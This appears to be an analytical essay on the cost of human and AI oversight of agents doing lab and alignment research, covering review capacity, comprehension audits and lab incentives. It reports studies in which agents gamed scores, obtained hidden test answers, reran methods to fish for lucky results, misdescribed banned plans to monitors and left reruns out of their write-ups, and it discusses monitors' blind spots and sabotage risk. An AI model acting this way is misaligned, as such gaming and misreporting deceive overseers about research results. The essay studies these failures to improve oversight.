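The number of pull requests that people commented on grew roughly in proportion to the number of reviewers, and the median reviewer commented on about three a month throughout. The formula predicts this if H stays fixed while A grows. People approved almost all the additional pull requests without comment or did not review them at all, and the number they did not review rose about ninefold.

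Yet the share of changes that developers later undid fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix within two weeks than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. For a company that wants working software, it suggests that much of the human review may have been unnecessary, or that the AI reviewers made up for its loss.

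The lower revert rate is much weaker evidence that less oversight is safe. Reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold, and the rate fell only because pull requests rose faster. People also revert only the problems they notice, so reverts and quick fixes miss slow damage, such as code that becomes harder to maintain. Most importantly, a revert rate measures whether the result was good enough to keep, which is outcome supervision. It doesn't measure whether anyone understood the change or whether the AI took a shortcut that happened to work. That may not matter much in a business application, but in alignment research a result that looks fine but rests on a bad method can be worse than no result.

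Human reviewers at the firm did scrutinize AI-written code. Comparing changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, He and colleagues found that those marked as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging and received about 9% more human comments. The AI-written changes did not go through more rounds of revision, which suggests that reviewers found them slower to assess rather than worse.

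### Letting AI read first

An AI reviewer can reduce the time people spend checking by reading everything and passing only the doubtful cases to them. Suppose 10 of 1,000 jobs have a serious fault, and the AI reviewer flags 8 of them along with 92 sound jobs. People then read 100 jobs instead of 1,000. In the earlier example, this cuts daily checking from 480 minutes to 48, well within the two hours available.

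The drawback is that nobody sees the two faults that the AI reviewer missed, however carefully people read the flagged jobs. The supervisor could use the remaining 72 minutes to read a random sixth of the jobs that passed, which would have about a 31% chance of catching at least one of them. Over many weeks, these random checks would also let the lab estimate how much its AI reviewer misses.

AI reviewers also create work for developers. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed and interviewed developers about code review, and only 1% of them had never used AI for it. 79% used AI to understand a change or guide their review, but 89% also checked whether the comments that AI tools had posted were valid. In the formula, an AI reviewer that is often wrong adds minutes to c while it removes hours from A.

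A model reviewing another model's work may also share its blind spots. Bodkin and colleagues quote roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher, who wrote that staff have no real choice but to ask a second copy of the company's Astra model to read what the first one produced. Roon thought people were still reading the code themselves only about one model generation earlier. If both copies misunderstand an experiment in the same way, the second will approve the first one's mistake, and a human who reads only flagged cases will not see it.

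Anthropic relies increasingly on automatic review. After pausing its higher-risk training environments, it built a classifier to monitor them. It also extended its offline monitoring, which examines work after it is done, to most other internal agentic use of its leading models. This greatly increases how much work is reviewed automatically, but the amount people review still depends on how many alerts they have time to read.

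### Spending the time where the risk is

Risk-based sampling means checking work more often where mistakes would do more harm. Suppose a supervisor oversees 40 agent-hours of work a day, with 8 spent on changes to shared training code and 32 on charts, small experiments and documentation. Reading every step of the training-code changes takes 96 minutes. If the supervisor has two hours a day for review, the remaining 24 minutes cover two of the other 32 agent-hours, or about 6%.

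Errors in training code deserve the extra time because they are harder to undo than a mistake in a chart, which usually takes an afternoon to fix. Bodkin and colleagues point out that if a flaw in research code affects a trained model, the lab may have to retrain it, and may never detect the flaw at all.

This approach is weak because somebody has to judge the risk before checking the work. A small change to how an experiment records its results might look harmless but lead a lab to the wrong conclusion about a model's safety. If the lab never samples work it has labelled low-risk, it can't find out that the label was wrong.

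People left to themselves do not necessarily review the riskiest work most closely. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, most pull requests written by people together with AI closed without explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code had theirs approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did, though they probably need more scrutiny because they know the code less well. In the *Level Up!* survey, a quarter of developers used AI to decide which changes within a pull request to look at most closely, and 13% used it to choose between pull requests. This is a kind of risk-based sampling, but it relies on an AI's judgement of where the risk lies.

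### Auditing what people understand

Bodkin and colleagues propose checking the researchers instead of the code. In a comprehension audit, independent auditors would choose a piece of research, ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI, much as a doctoral student defends a thesis, and grade their answers. A team that failed would have to pause that work, and any release that depends on it, until it had fixed the problem. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its permission to release anything, and the lab would have to withdraw the affected releases.

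The auditors would judge a "contribution", a unit of work with a single purpose, such as a new training recipe or a completed experiment and its conclusions. A contribution may consist of hundreds of agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results has to answer for all of it, however much of it an AI did, though team members can divide the knowledge among themselves.

Contributors need a thorough understanding of the design, of how the implementation behaves and of the process they followed, and good familiarity with the main findings and the analysis. They do not have to explain why a model behaves as it does beyond what the industry as a whole understands, since nobody could.

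On paper, this takes very little human time. Suppose a contribution took 2,000 agent-hours, and three people each spend two hours preparing for the audit and two hours in it. That comes to 720 minutes, or 0.36 minutes per agent-hour, compared with the 12 minutes assumed above for reading the steps. Bodkin and colleagues accordingly expect only "modest process overhead".

The overhead leaves out the time researchers need to understand the work. Because they don't know which contributions the auditors will choose, they have to understand all of them well enough to pass. Bodkin and colleagues count this as a benefit, and cite earlier experiments in which people who felt accountable for decisions checked automated advice more carefully. But if the audits succeed, researchers will spend many more hours reading, and those hours are also a safety tax. Researchers who don't have the time will either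 fail audits or run fewer agents.

Researchers may be losing their understanding of the work that models do for them. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that researchers are losing the ability and the will to take true ownership of work that models drive, and added, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Bodkin and colleagues also analysed leading open-source AI projects and found that output was rising while human review comments per line of code were falling. They cite a randomised experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which developers who learned a new programming library with AI's help ended up worse at understanding concepts, reading code and debugging. If that holds for AI researchers, heavy use of agents raises c as well as A, because people who understand less need longer to check each hour of work.

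An audit can also pass work that is wrong, because a team that understands its work may still have overlooked a bug or drawn the wrong conclusion. And since auditors check only a sample, they will miss most one-off failures. Comprehension audits are best suited to detecting a general decline in understanding, which neither revert rates nor AI reviewers would reveal.

### Customers bring their own reviewers

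When a lab sells an agent, the customer supplies most of the supervision. Each new customer brings at least one person who knows what they wanted and can see whether they got it. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Claude did more work per instruction when the user knew more about the subject. But in internal research, every additional hour of supervision has to come from the lab's own staff, usually from someone who could be doing research.

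Customers' supervision is often light. According to Anthropic figures cited in CFA UK's *Technology and Innovation Community*, new users let Claude Code run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, so they seem to have switched from approving every step to watching for trouble. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. These questions alert people when the agent is unsure, but not when it is confidently wrong.

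Customers' time is limited too, as the software company's overloaded reviewers show, but they probably have far less agent work per person to check. In April 2026 that company spent an average of $856 a month per developer on Claude Code, or about $41 per working day. The median OpenAI researcher used about 15 times as much in mid-August and nearly 60 times as much in October. The comparison is imperfect because the dates differ, the company's spending had risen 20-fold in nine months, and its figure leaves out other AI tools. Still, the company was unusually keen on AI and did not limit its developers' use of these tools, so most customers probably spent less.

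A lab's researchers know the systems well, which should make c smaller, and they can inspect records of the agent's work that customers may not get. But they would need to review much faster than customers to make up for the difference in volume. If a customer's developer had 2 agent-hours a day to check and a researcher had 46, the researcher would have to check each agent-hour about 23 times as fast to cover the same share in the same time.

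Time for supervision is therefore probably scarcer inside a lab than among its customers, even though money and computing may be easier to find there. A lab can ease this shortage by limiting how many agents its staff run. If a researcher has two hours a day for checking and each agent-hour takes 12 minutes to check, they could check everything by running 10 agent-hours a day instead of 46, but they would lose more than three quarters of the agents' work.

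## Can automated alignment research be checked well enough to justify the cost?

Giving up most of the agents' work in order to check the rest makes sense only if the checks catch mistakes that matter. Suppose a result has a probability p of being wrong, a check catches a share d of the wrong results, and acting on a wrong result costs L. The check is worth buying if it costs less than

p × d × L

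If 10% of results are wrong, a check catches half of the wrong ones, and each uncaught error costs $100,000, a lab should pay up to $5,000 to check a result. If an automatic test has already removed nine tenths of the wrong results, about 1% of the remaining results are wrong, and the same check is worth about $500.

In alignment research, a wrong result can do enormous harm because it might persuade a lab to release a dangerous model. Almost any check that works is therefore worth its cost, but it is uncertain how likely a check is to catch a wrong result. If that chance is close to zero, the check wastes money and may also make people more confident in a wrong result.

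### Judging the research or the researcher

In 2025 Carlsmith looked at how difficulties in evaluating alignment research might prevent labs from automating it. An evaluator can look at the output, such as a proof or a paper, or at the process that produced it, including the AI system and how its developer trained it. "Process" is broader here than in process supervision, which judges the steps of a single task. Most real evaluations mix the two approaches. A journal referee, for example, reads the paper but also trusts a careful laboratory a little more.

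People can judge an AI's output by reading it themselves or with help from other AI systems. Carlsmith isn't sure how far such help can go. He thinks it seems hard, for example, to equip average online crowd workers to evaluate new research in string theory. A lab can also judge the process that produced the output. It can test the AI on tasks where good checks exist and study whether its performance carries over to tasks where they don't, or it can try to read the AI's internal workings. Carlsmith thinks behavioural tests could be extremely powerful even if the lab can't read those workings, provided the AI isn't deliberately misleading its testers.

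Carlsmith sorts research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. "Number-go-up" research, which includes a lot of capability research, succeeds if it improves a clear measure. "Normal science" is judged by whether a hypothesis fits the data or the mathematics is right. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or futurism, no experiment or proof can settle a dispute, so people have to rely on reasoning. Carlsmith regards much alignment research as normal science, but some of it is conceptual, and people have been much less successful at reaching agreement on conceptual questions.

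Costly process checks should therefore add most where nobody can test the output and least where a good measure exists. However, even measurable work contains judgements that no measure covers. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives the example of an agent that searches a model for bad behaviour and has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test and how to interpret what the model does. Alignment scores are also only stand-ins for what researchers care about, since a lab can't deploy a powerful AI where it could do serious harm just to see whether it does.

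### A problem with a single score

The best evidence on research with measurable results comes from two Anthropic experiments in 2026. In the April experiment on weak models supervising strong ones, agents closed 97% of the performance gap between the weak and strong models, and people closed 23%. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked for five days, sharing findings and code. The two human researchers spent seven days on four methods from earlier papers. If they worked eight hours a day at $150 an hour, the rate in Anthropic's later study, their attempt cost $16,800. The agents cost $18,000, so they achieved a much better score for about the same money.

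The agents developed their methods on one task, predicting which of two chat answers people prefer. Their best method also worked on other tasks, closing 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. The second-best method closed 75% of the gap in mathematics but made performance worse in coding.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried one of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training systems. It gained only half a point, which was within the margin of error. They suspect the cause was their simple way of extracting the model's preferences, and they tried only one idea. But they also found that the agents tend to exploit features of the particular data and models they work with.

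The agents gamed the measure too. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak supervisor and chose that answer. In coding, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge. Others tried many random starting points and kept the one that scored best, or obtained some of the hidden test answers. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, and when they fixed the set-up, the agents found new ones.

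Some of the tricks exploited patterns in the data, and these also worked on the harder, unfamiliar mathematics and coding questions that Wen and colleagues had set aside as a test, because the same patterns held there. This was a good outcome check, but only a process check, which looked at how the methods worked, showed that they had nothing to do with weak supervision. Wen and colleagues report that understanding and verifying the agents' solutions took far less time than inventing them would have.

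### Ten alignment failures

Anthropic's second experiment, in August, gave agents a broader job with stricter checks. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train ten faults out of small open models. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one graphics processor (GPU), and received a score from a separate program.

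The score came from three to five public benchmarks per fault. For each benchmark, it measured the share of the gap to a perfect result that the training closed:

(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that went from 0.4 to 0.7 would have closed half its gap. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, so gains of 80% and 20% count as 40% instead of the 50% an ordinary average would give, and a model that gains nothing on one benchmark scores zero overall. This makes it harder to score well by improving only on the easiest benchmark.

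Chen and colleagues report these results for the best method in each main run:

| Alignment failure | What the model does | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the real goal | 96% |
| Deception | Says what it knows to be false when pressed | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in its data | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
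| Social bias | Lets a person's group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or misuses personal information | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

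The top method for each fault also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The gains held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also held in nearly all cases under Petri, an automated audit in which one AI invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour from another. But when agents optimised only one benchmark, the result didn't generalise.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each proposing methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers submitted one idea and could not revise it, while the agents kept the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, which exaggerates their result. If 150 equally good methods had a random measurement error of three points, the top one would score about eight points too high on average.

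An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five agents running for 48 hours cost at most $960 per fault, less than the $1,200 for eight hours of one person's work. Agents in the study proposed 1,601 methods, each of which took half an hour to train, for a total of about 800 GPU-hours, plus the time for scoring.

The researchers put much of their effort into the benchmarks, reading about 25 questions and 25 model responses from each before accepting it. Each fault had four to six benchmarks, including a hidden one, so they read at least 2,000 items, which would take about 33 hours at a minute each. They didn't need to supply research directions, because agents that started from a human idea did about as well as those that chose their own.

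A check blocked the agents from submitting any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, school mathematics or ability to follow instructions. Instruction-following still fell for all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, and mathematics fell by 10 points in the model trained against reward hacking, although Anthropic's summary says the fixes worked without degrading capabilities. The check allowed these losses because each was within the margin of error, and it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

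Instruction-following dropped in all ten results, which is unlikely to be chance. If training had no effect, the odds of ten drops would be about one in 1,024, the same as ten coin tosses all landing heads, though the results aren't fully independent because some faults share a starting model. The methods probably carry a performance tax, which a test with more questions could measure using few resources.

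Two AI monitors checked each proposal for cheating before training. One checked the code for banned data or help from a stronger model. The other checked that the code matched the agent's written description, which the agent could not change after seeing its results. A later review of the agents' full records, including their reasoning, found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%). In 26 cases, the agent had rerun the same method hoping for a luckier score. In others, it had imitated a benchmark's format in its training data or misdescribed a banned plan. Only one of the 39 methods ranked in the top three for the fault it targeted, and none became a reported result.

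The 2.4% figure includes only the cheating that the monitor caught. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of it, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal plans to cheat in its chain of thought. If the monitor caught only half, the true rate would be about 5%.

**A production model.** Chen and colleagues then asked Claude Sonnet 5 to align a slightly stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 saved before most of Anthropic's alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The best set had about 2,400 examples. Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its usual procedure.

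The result is impressive, but the agent's version leaves 35% of the gap open, a quarter more than the 28% left by the released version. The agent was also optimising its score on the audit that produced the 65%. That audit covers only ten faults, and Anthropic's normal training has to deal with many more. A version of the study with a narrower title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, says that nobody tested whether the gains survive extensive further reinforcement learning, which a real model might have to go through before release.

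Some faults will also take longer to measure, so checking for them would be slow even with a perfect measure. If a fault appears only after an agent has worked for two days, five agents can test only five methods in 48 hours, compared with about 150 in this study.

### Work that people had to grade

The research organisation Epoch AI tested models on 11 tasks from its own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The tasks have no single score, and Epoch graded the results by the standards it applies to its staff. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that in October the two leading models met 65% of the requirements on average, and did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones. They note that a person who submitted work at that level would have to revise it.

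One reported mistake shows what a process check can add. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Someone who read only the conclusion might have believed it, but anyone who looked at the empty answers could have found the flaw in a few minutes.

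Hong and colleagues also found that the models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that six newer models all still fell short of Epoch's standard for its employees, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

An agent's report on its own work can mislead even when the research has a clear score. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of the published gain after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5 achieved none. Both inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and benefiting from random variation.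 Fable 5 described its reruns in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention them at all.

Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of the AI's research carefully, which would make the AI less useful. That seems too pessimistic for this trick, which was also the most common one in Chen's study. A lab can ignore the figure the agent reported and train the final method several more times from new random starting points. If training takes half an hour, five repeats take two and a half GPU-hours and almost no human time. The exaggerated claims of novelty take more work to check, because the checker has to know the earlier research.

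### When reviewers share the author's blind spots

AI did most of the cheap checks in these experiments. In the August study, Opus 4.8 proposed the methods, reviewed the code and looked for cheating afterwards. Many researchers object that this isn't an independent check. Human scientists catch errors partly because different groups make different mistakes and criticise one another, which copies of one model are much less likely to do.

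Suppose agents make 1,000 errors. The model can't recognise 150 of them at all, and each reviewing copy misses a random 10% of the other 850. One reviewer then misses 235 errors. The table compares adding more copies with adding reviewers who miss the same number but fail independently:

| Number of reviewers | Errors missed by independent reviewers | Errors missed by copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
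| 1 | 235 | 235 |
| 2 | 55 | 159 |
| 3 | 13 | 151 |

A third copy of the AI reviewer catches only about eight more errors, and no number of copies will bring the number of missed errors below 150. A lab that tripled its spending on AI review would be paying a large safety tax for very little improvement.

Some evidence suggests that models share blind spots. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports a study of 20 models in which more capable models were no less biased towards their own work, and could be more so. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* points out that an AI judge has the same limitations as the AI workers it grades. For instance, to catch a fake in a 3D design, the judge has to open the project and inspect the geometry, and a model that can't reliably use the software won't do so.

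Using another company's model to check the research may help less than hoped. Toloka's *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move* found that when models from two labs failed the same task, they shared at least one identical error 71% of the time, against a baseline of 30%. Toloka sells data and testing services to AI developers. Its tasks involved company policies, so the figure may not apply to alignment research.

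Human review doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that training on human feedback rewards research that looks right to people, so the remaining errors tend to be ones people overlook. Agents also make mistakes that a human reviewer wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might give a test file a name that reveals to the model that it is being tested, which few human researchers would do.

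Shared errors matter even more when a lab combines many results into one judgement about safety. Suppose a lab thinks there is a 50% chance that its next model is secretly pursuing goals of its own. Ten papers each provide evidence that is twice as likely if the model is safe as if it isn't. If the ten results are independent, the odds in favour of safety become 2¹⁰ to 1, and the chance of danger falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers provide no evidence either way. The chance of danger is then about 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50%, or 5%, and a hundred more papers based on the same theory would barely change it.

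Researchers who are more optimistic about automation reply that people will continue to evaluate the most important results for some time. They add that when people discover a shared error, they can correct it in every copy of the model by changing the instructions, which is easier than changing the habits of a whole profession. These researchers also think most of the small judgements in a research project don't matter much. Critics answer that such judgements occur throughout the project, from the structure of the code to the choice of what to plot, so nobody knows in advance which ones to check.

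Human researchers make correlated mistakes too, which supports the optimists. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travelled through an invisible "aether", despite a lack of evidence, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. But physics recovered because people could keep testing and the wrong theory did little damage in the meantime. A lab that wrongly believes its model is safe may release it before anyone finds the mistake.

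Some checks, however, don't depend on a reviewer's judgement. A model with misconceptions scores badly on a benchmark with correct answers, even if other models share those misconceptions. Repeating an experiment from new random starting points or on a different model also exposes errors that every AI reviewer would overlook. The objection therefore applies much less to work with good tests than to work that depends on somebody's opinion.

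### Matching the check to the research

Cheap checks are usually enough for training methods that target known, measurable faults. A lab needs several different benchmarks, a hidden test, repeat runs and automatic monitoring, and a person should read the winning method to see why it works. If that reading takes four hours at $150 an hour, it adds $600, a tax of about 63% on the $960 it costs to run five agents on one fault. Reading all 150 proposals as closely would cost $90,000, about 94 times as much as the agents, and take 600 hours of scarce expert time. It would add little, because the lab will discard almost all of them.

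Experiments that try to explain something need more checking. If an agent concludes that a certain kind of training causes deception, there may be no hidden benchmark to test that conclusion against. Someone has to inspect the set-up and the raw results, and another team should repeat any experiment that the lab plans to rely on. For a $2,000 experiment, a full repeat and a day of a researcher's time would cost $3,200, a tax of 160%. That is well within the 10-fold tax that Leike thought might be tolerable for alignment research, but the lab may find it harder to spare the researcher than the money. Exploratory experiments can do without most of this checking, since a false lead usually wastes only one more experiment.

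Conceptual research needs the most expensive checks. It includes deciding whether a benchmark measures what matters, which research directions are worth pursuing, and whether the combined evidence shows that a model is safe. A lab could have five experts spend a month on such a question for about $120,000, which is tiny compared with the cost of a leading model. But their review won't catch a mistaken assumption that they share with the agents. Until labs know how often such reviews catch errors, they shouldn't let agents make these judgements on their own.

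Labs can estimate d for work that otherwise has no score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* proposes hiding errors in a collection of research papers and counting how many the reviewers find, or giving agents research problems that people have solved too recently for the agents to have seen the solutions. Agents could largely run these experiments themselves. Carlsmith makes a similar case for automating empirical research first, because it can produce better ways to evaluate the conceptual work.

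## Do labs have reason to pay the tax inside?

A lab weighs mainly the gains and losses that fall on itself, so a safety check can seem not worthwhile to the lab even when the benefit to the public far exceeds the burden of running it. When a lab uses its own agents rather than selling them, it bears more of the losses but also captures more of the gains from moving fast.

### Damage that falls on the lab

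Suppose agents make 1,000 changes to the code behind a $100 million training run, and one unchecked change in 10,000 would ruin the run. The expected loss is $10 million. A check that catches half of the bad changes would save the lab an expected $5 million, so the lab has a selfish reason to pay up to $5,000 to check each change. If a customer's agents ruined the customer's own project, the customer would bear most of the loss, and the lab would lose money mainly through refunds and lost business.

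The risk of sabotage gives a lab the same reason to accept the safety tax internally. In summer 2025, Anthropic assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe, including when used by its own staff as well as by customers. It judged the risk very low but not negligible, according to the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests leading AI models and reviews labs' claims about them.

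Labs have a weaker incentive to pay for protection against false safety results. If agents wrongly find a new model safe, the lab can release it sooner and earn money from it, and any harm falls mostly on other people. Suppose such a mistake has a one in 1,000 chance of causing an accident that costs the world $1 trillion, for an expected harm of $1 billion. The owners of a lab worth $200 billion can't lose more than the lab, so their expected loss is $200 million, and they would pay for only about a fifth of the protection worth buying. The people who run labs may pay for more than that, because they would suffer in a catastrophe like anyone else and many took the job to prevent one.

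A lab can also impose checks on its staff more easily than on its customers. A researcher who dislikes waiting for approval can't switch to a rival's agent without changing jobs. Some might leave, but careful practices may also attract people. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports that many recruits chose Anthropic, which he runs, because of some responsible practice, and that rivals took more interest in the practice after recruits told them this. He gives no figures, and a recruit is more likely to have heard of a published commitment than of a rule about approving agents' changes to code.

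### What a slowdown would cost

The main reason for labs to avoid the tax internally is speed. The best public measure of how much internal AI speeds up a lab is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

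A lab working at twice its old pace makes 24 months of old-pace progress in a year instead of 12. If AI caused 80% of the extra 12 months, it added 9.6 months. If a safety tax removed a tenth of that contribution, the lab would lose about one month of old-pace progress a year.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI itself deserves less than half of the credit. Researchers, human or AI, come up with ideas and write the code to test them, and computing runs the tests. Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to

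labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI multiplies a lab's labour by K, the lab has a strong incentive to multiply its research compute by K too, because new ideas would otherwise have to wait for compute. When both rise K-fold, so does progress. On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55% of the rise and compute for 45%, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

The table shows how much the loss from a slowdown depends on these estimates. The pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if the comparison includes other labs' models. Those rows all assume that AI's share is 80%.

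| Estimate | Pace (old pace = 1) | AI's share of the increase | Months AI adds per year | Cost of losing a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's central estimate | 2.0 | 80% | 9.6 | 1.0 month |
| With Tadepalli's correction | 2.0 | 44% | 5.3 | 0.5 months |
| With other labs' models included | 1.4 | 80% | 3.8 | 0.4 months |
| Top of METR's range | 2.9 | 80% | 18.2 | 1.8 months |
| Bottom of METR's range | 1.1 | 80% | 1.0 | 0.1 months |

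The right share to use in estimating a safety tax depends on what the lab does with its machines. If the lab slows its agents but keeps the same machines running experiments, the slowdown affects only the 44%. If it has fewer ideas to test and moves some machines to other work, the slowdown also affects the part that Tadepalli attributes to computing, and METR's 80% is the closer estimate.

Tadepalli's formula can also be used to compare kinds of oversight. Suppose agents use a fifth of a lab's research compute and experiments use the rest. Adding a second model that reads everything doubles the agents' share to two fifths, so experiments lose a quarter of their compute and software progress slows by 12% (0.75^0.45 = 0.88). If the lab instead makes its agents wait for people, and this halves useful labour, progress slows by 32% (0.5^0.55 = 0.68). On these assumptions, waiting for people slows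 progress more than twice as much as adding the second model.

A very large tax would cancel the benefit of using agents. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that AI must be multiplying Anthropic's research labour about tenfold to double the overall pace of progress, because labour is only one input. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, calls the figure very uncertain. If it is roughly right, a tax that cut the labour tenfold would return capability research to about its pace before agents. Leike thought alignment research might bear a tax of that size, but no lab in a race would accept it on the work that produces its next model.

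Labs may soon lose more progress when they delay. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If progress were three times as fast as before, a one-month delay would forgo what used to take three months. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, though, so the loss on messier work may be smaller.

### Little credit for what nobody sees

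A company that makes its product safer can expect outsiders to notice. Gray Swan tested 20 models for cheating and published a ranking, but no outsider can run a similar test on the checks a lab applies to its own agents. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) points out that details about the technology and its risks have come mainly from the companies.

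Even METR, which saw a great deal, could publish only part of it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the redactions removed "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Competition between developers makes internal oversight more burdensome and also makes it harder to show to outsiders. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers another part of the report, disclosed that the company could have vetoed publication or removed any passage. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

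The August 2026 risk report shows how much can depend on a private number. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. The private version put the central estimate just below two and described a figure above two as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress. As Cotra describes it, the company meets the threshold when progress is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but concluded that the models had plausibly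 already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Labs therefore earn more goodwill from sacrifices that people can see. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises Amodei's recent reply to a critic, which listed safety choices that had cost Anthropic money. These included using strict filters against biological weapons, delaying Claude Mythos Preview and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Customers or competitors could see each of these. A lab that made its researchers spend an extra hour a day reading their agents' work would also be making a real sacrifice, but it would have trouble proving it.

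### The market price of a lab's own computing

In October 2026 Anthropic published its registration statement, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public. As Gan quotes it, the filing describes the company's computing as "a single, fungible pool" that it allocates among research, model development, customers and internal use. Demand for computing has historically exceeded the available capacity, according to the filing. Anthropic has also spent years building software that assigns work to different chips across several cloud providers, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

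If customers want more computing than a lab can supply, the lab could have sold each hour of computing that a model uses to check a researcher's agent. The lab then loses the sale as well as the use of the chip when it does internal oversight, even though it makes no payment.

Anthropic's accounts give a rough idea of the price. In the second quarter of 2026, it spent $5.6 billion on computing and earned $11.6 billion in revenue, or about $2 per dollar of computing. But Gan calculates from the filing that at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of the year served paying customers. If that share held in the second quarter, about $1.5 billion of computing produced all the revenue, or nearly $8 per dollar. The next customer in the queue probably pays less than the average one, but even at half the average, moving $1 million of computing from customers to oversight would cost almost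 $4 million in sales.

The lab could take the computing from research instead, but that also has a cost. Anthropic already keeps most of its computing for internal use, although customers would buy more of it. Presumably it values the last unit of research compute at least as highly as the sale it gives up. The price customers would pay is therefore a fair measure of what internal oversight costs a lab, whether the computing comes from research or from sales. If OpenAI is equally short of capacity, $2,400 a day is a realistic estimate of what the median OpenAI researcher's agent work cost the company.

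There are exceptions. Anthropic warns in its filing that if its needs change, it may be left with leased or dedicated equipment that doesn't suit them. Some capacity is also idle at any moment. A model that reviews finished work could use it at night at almost no extra cost, but a model that has to approve each step before the agent continues can't wait for capacity to become idle.

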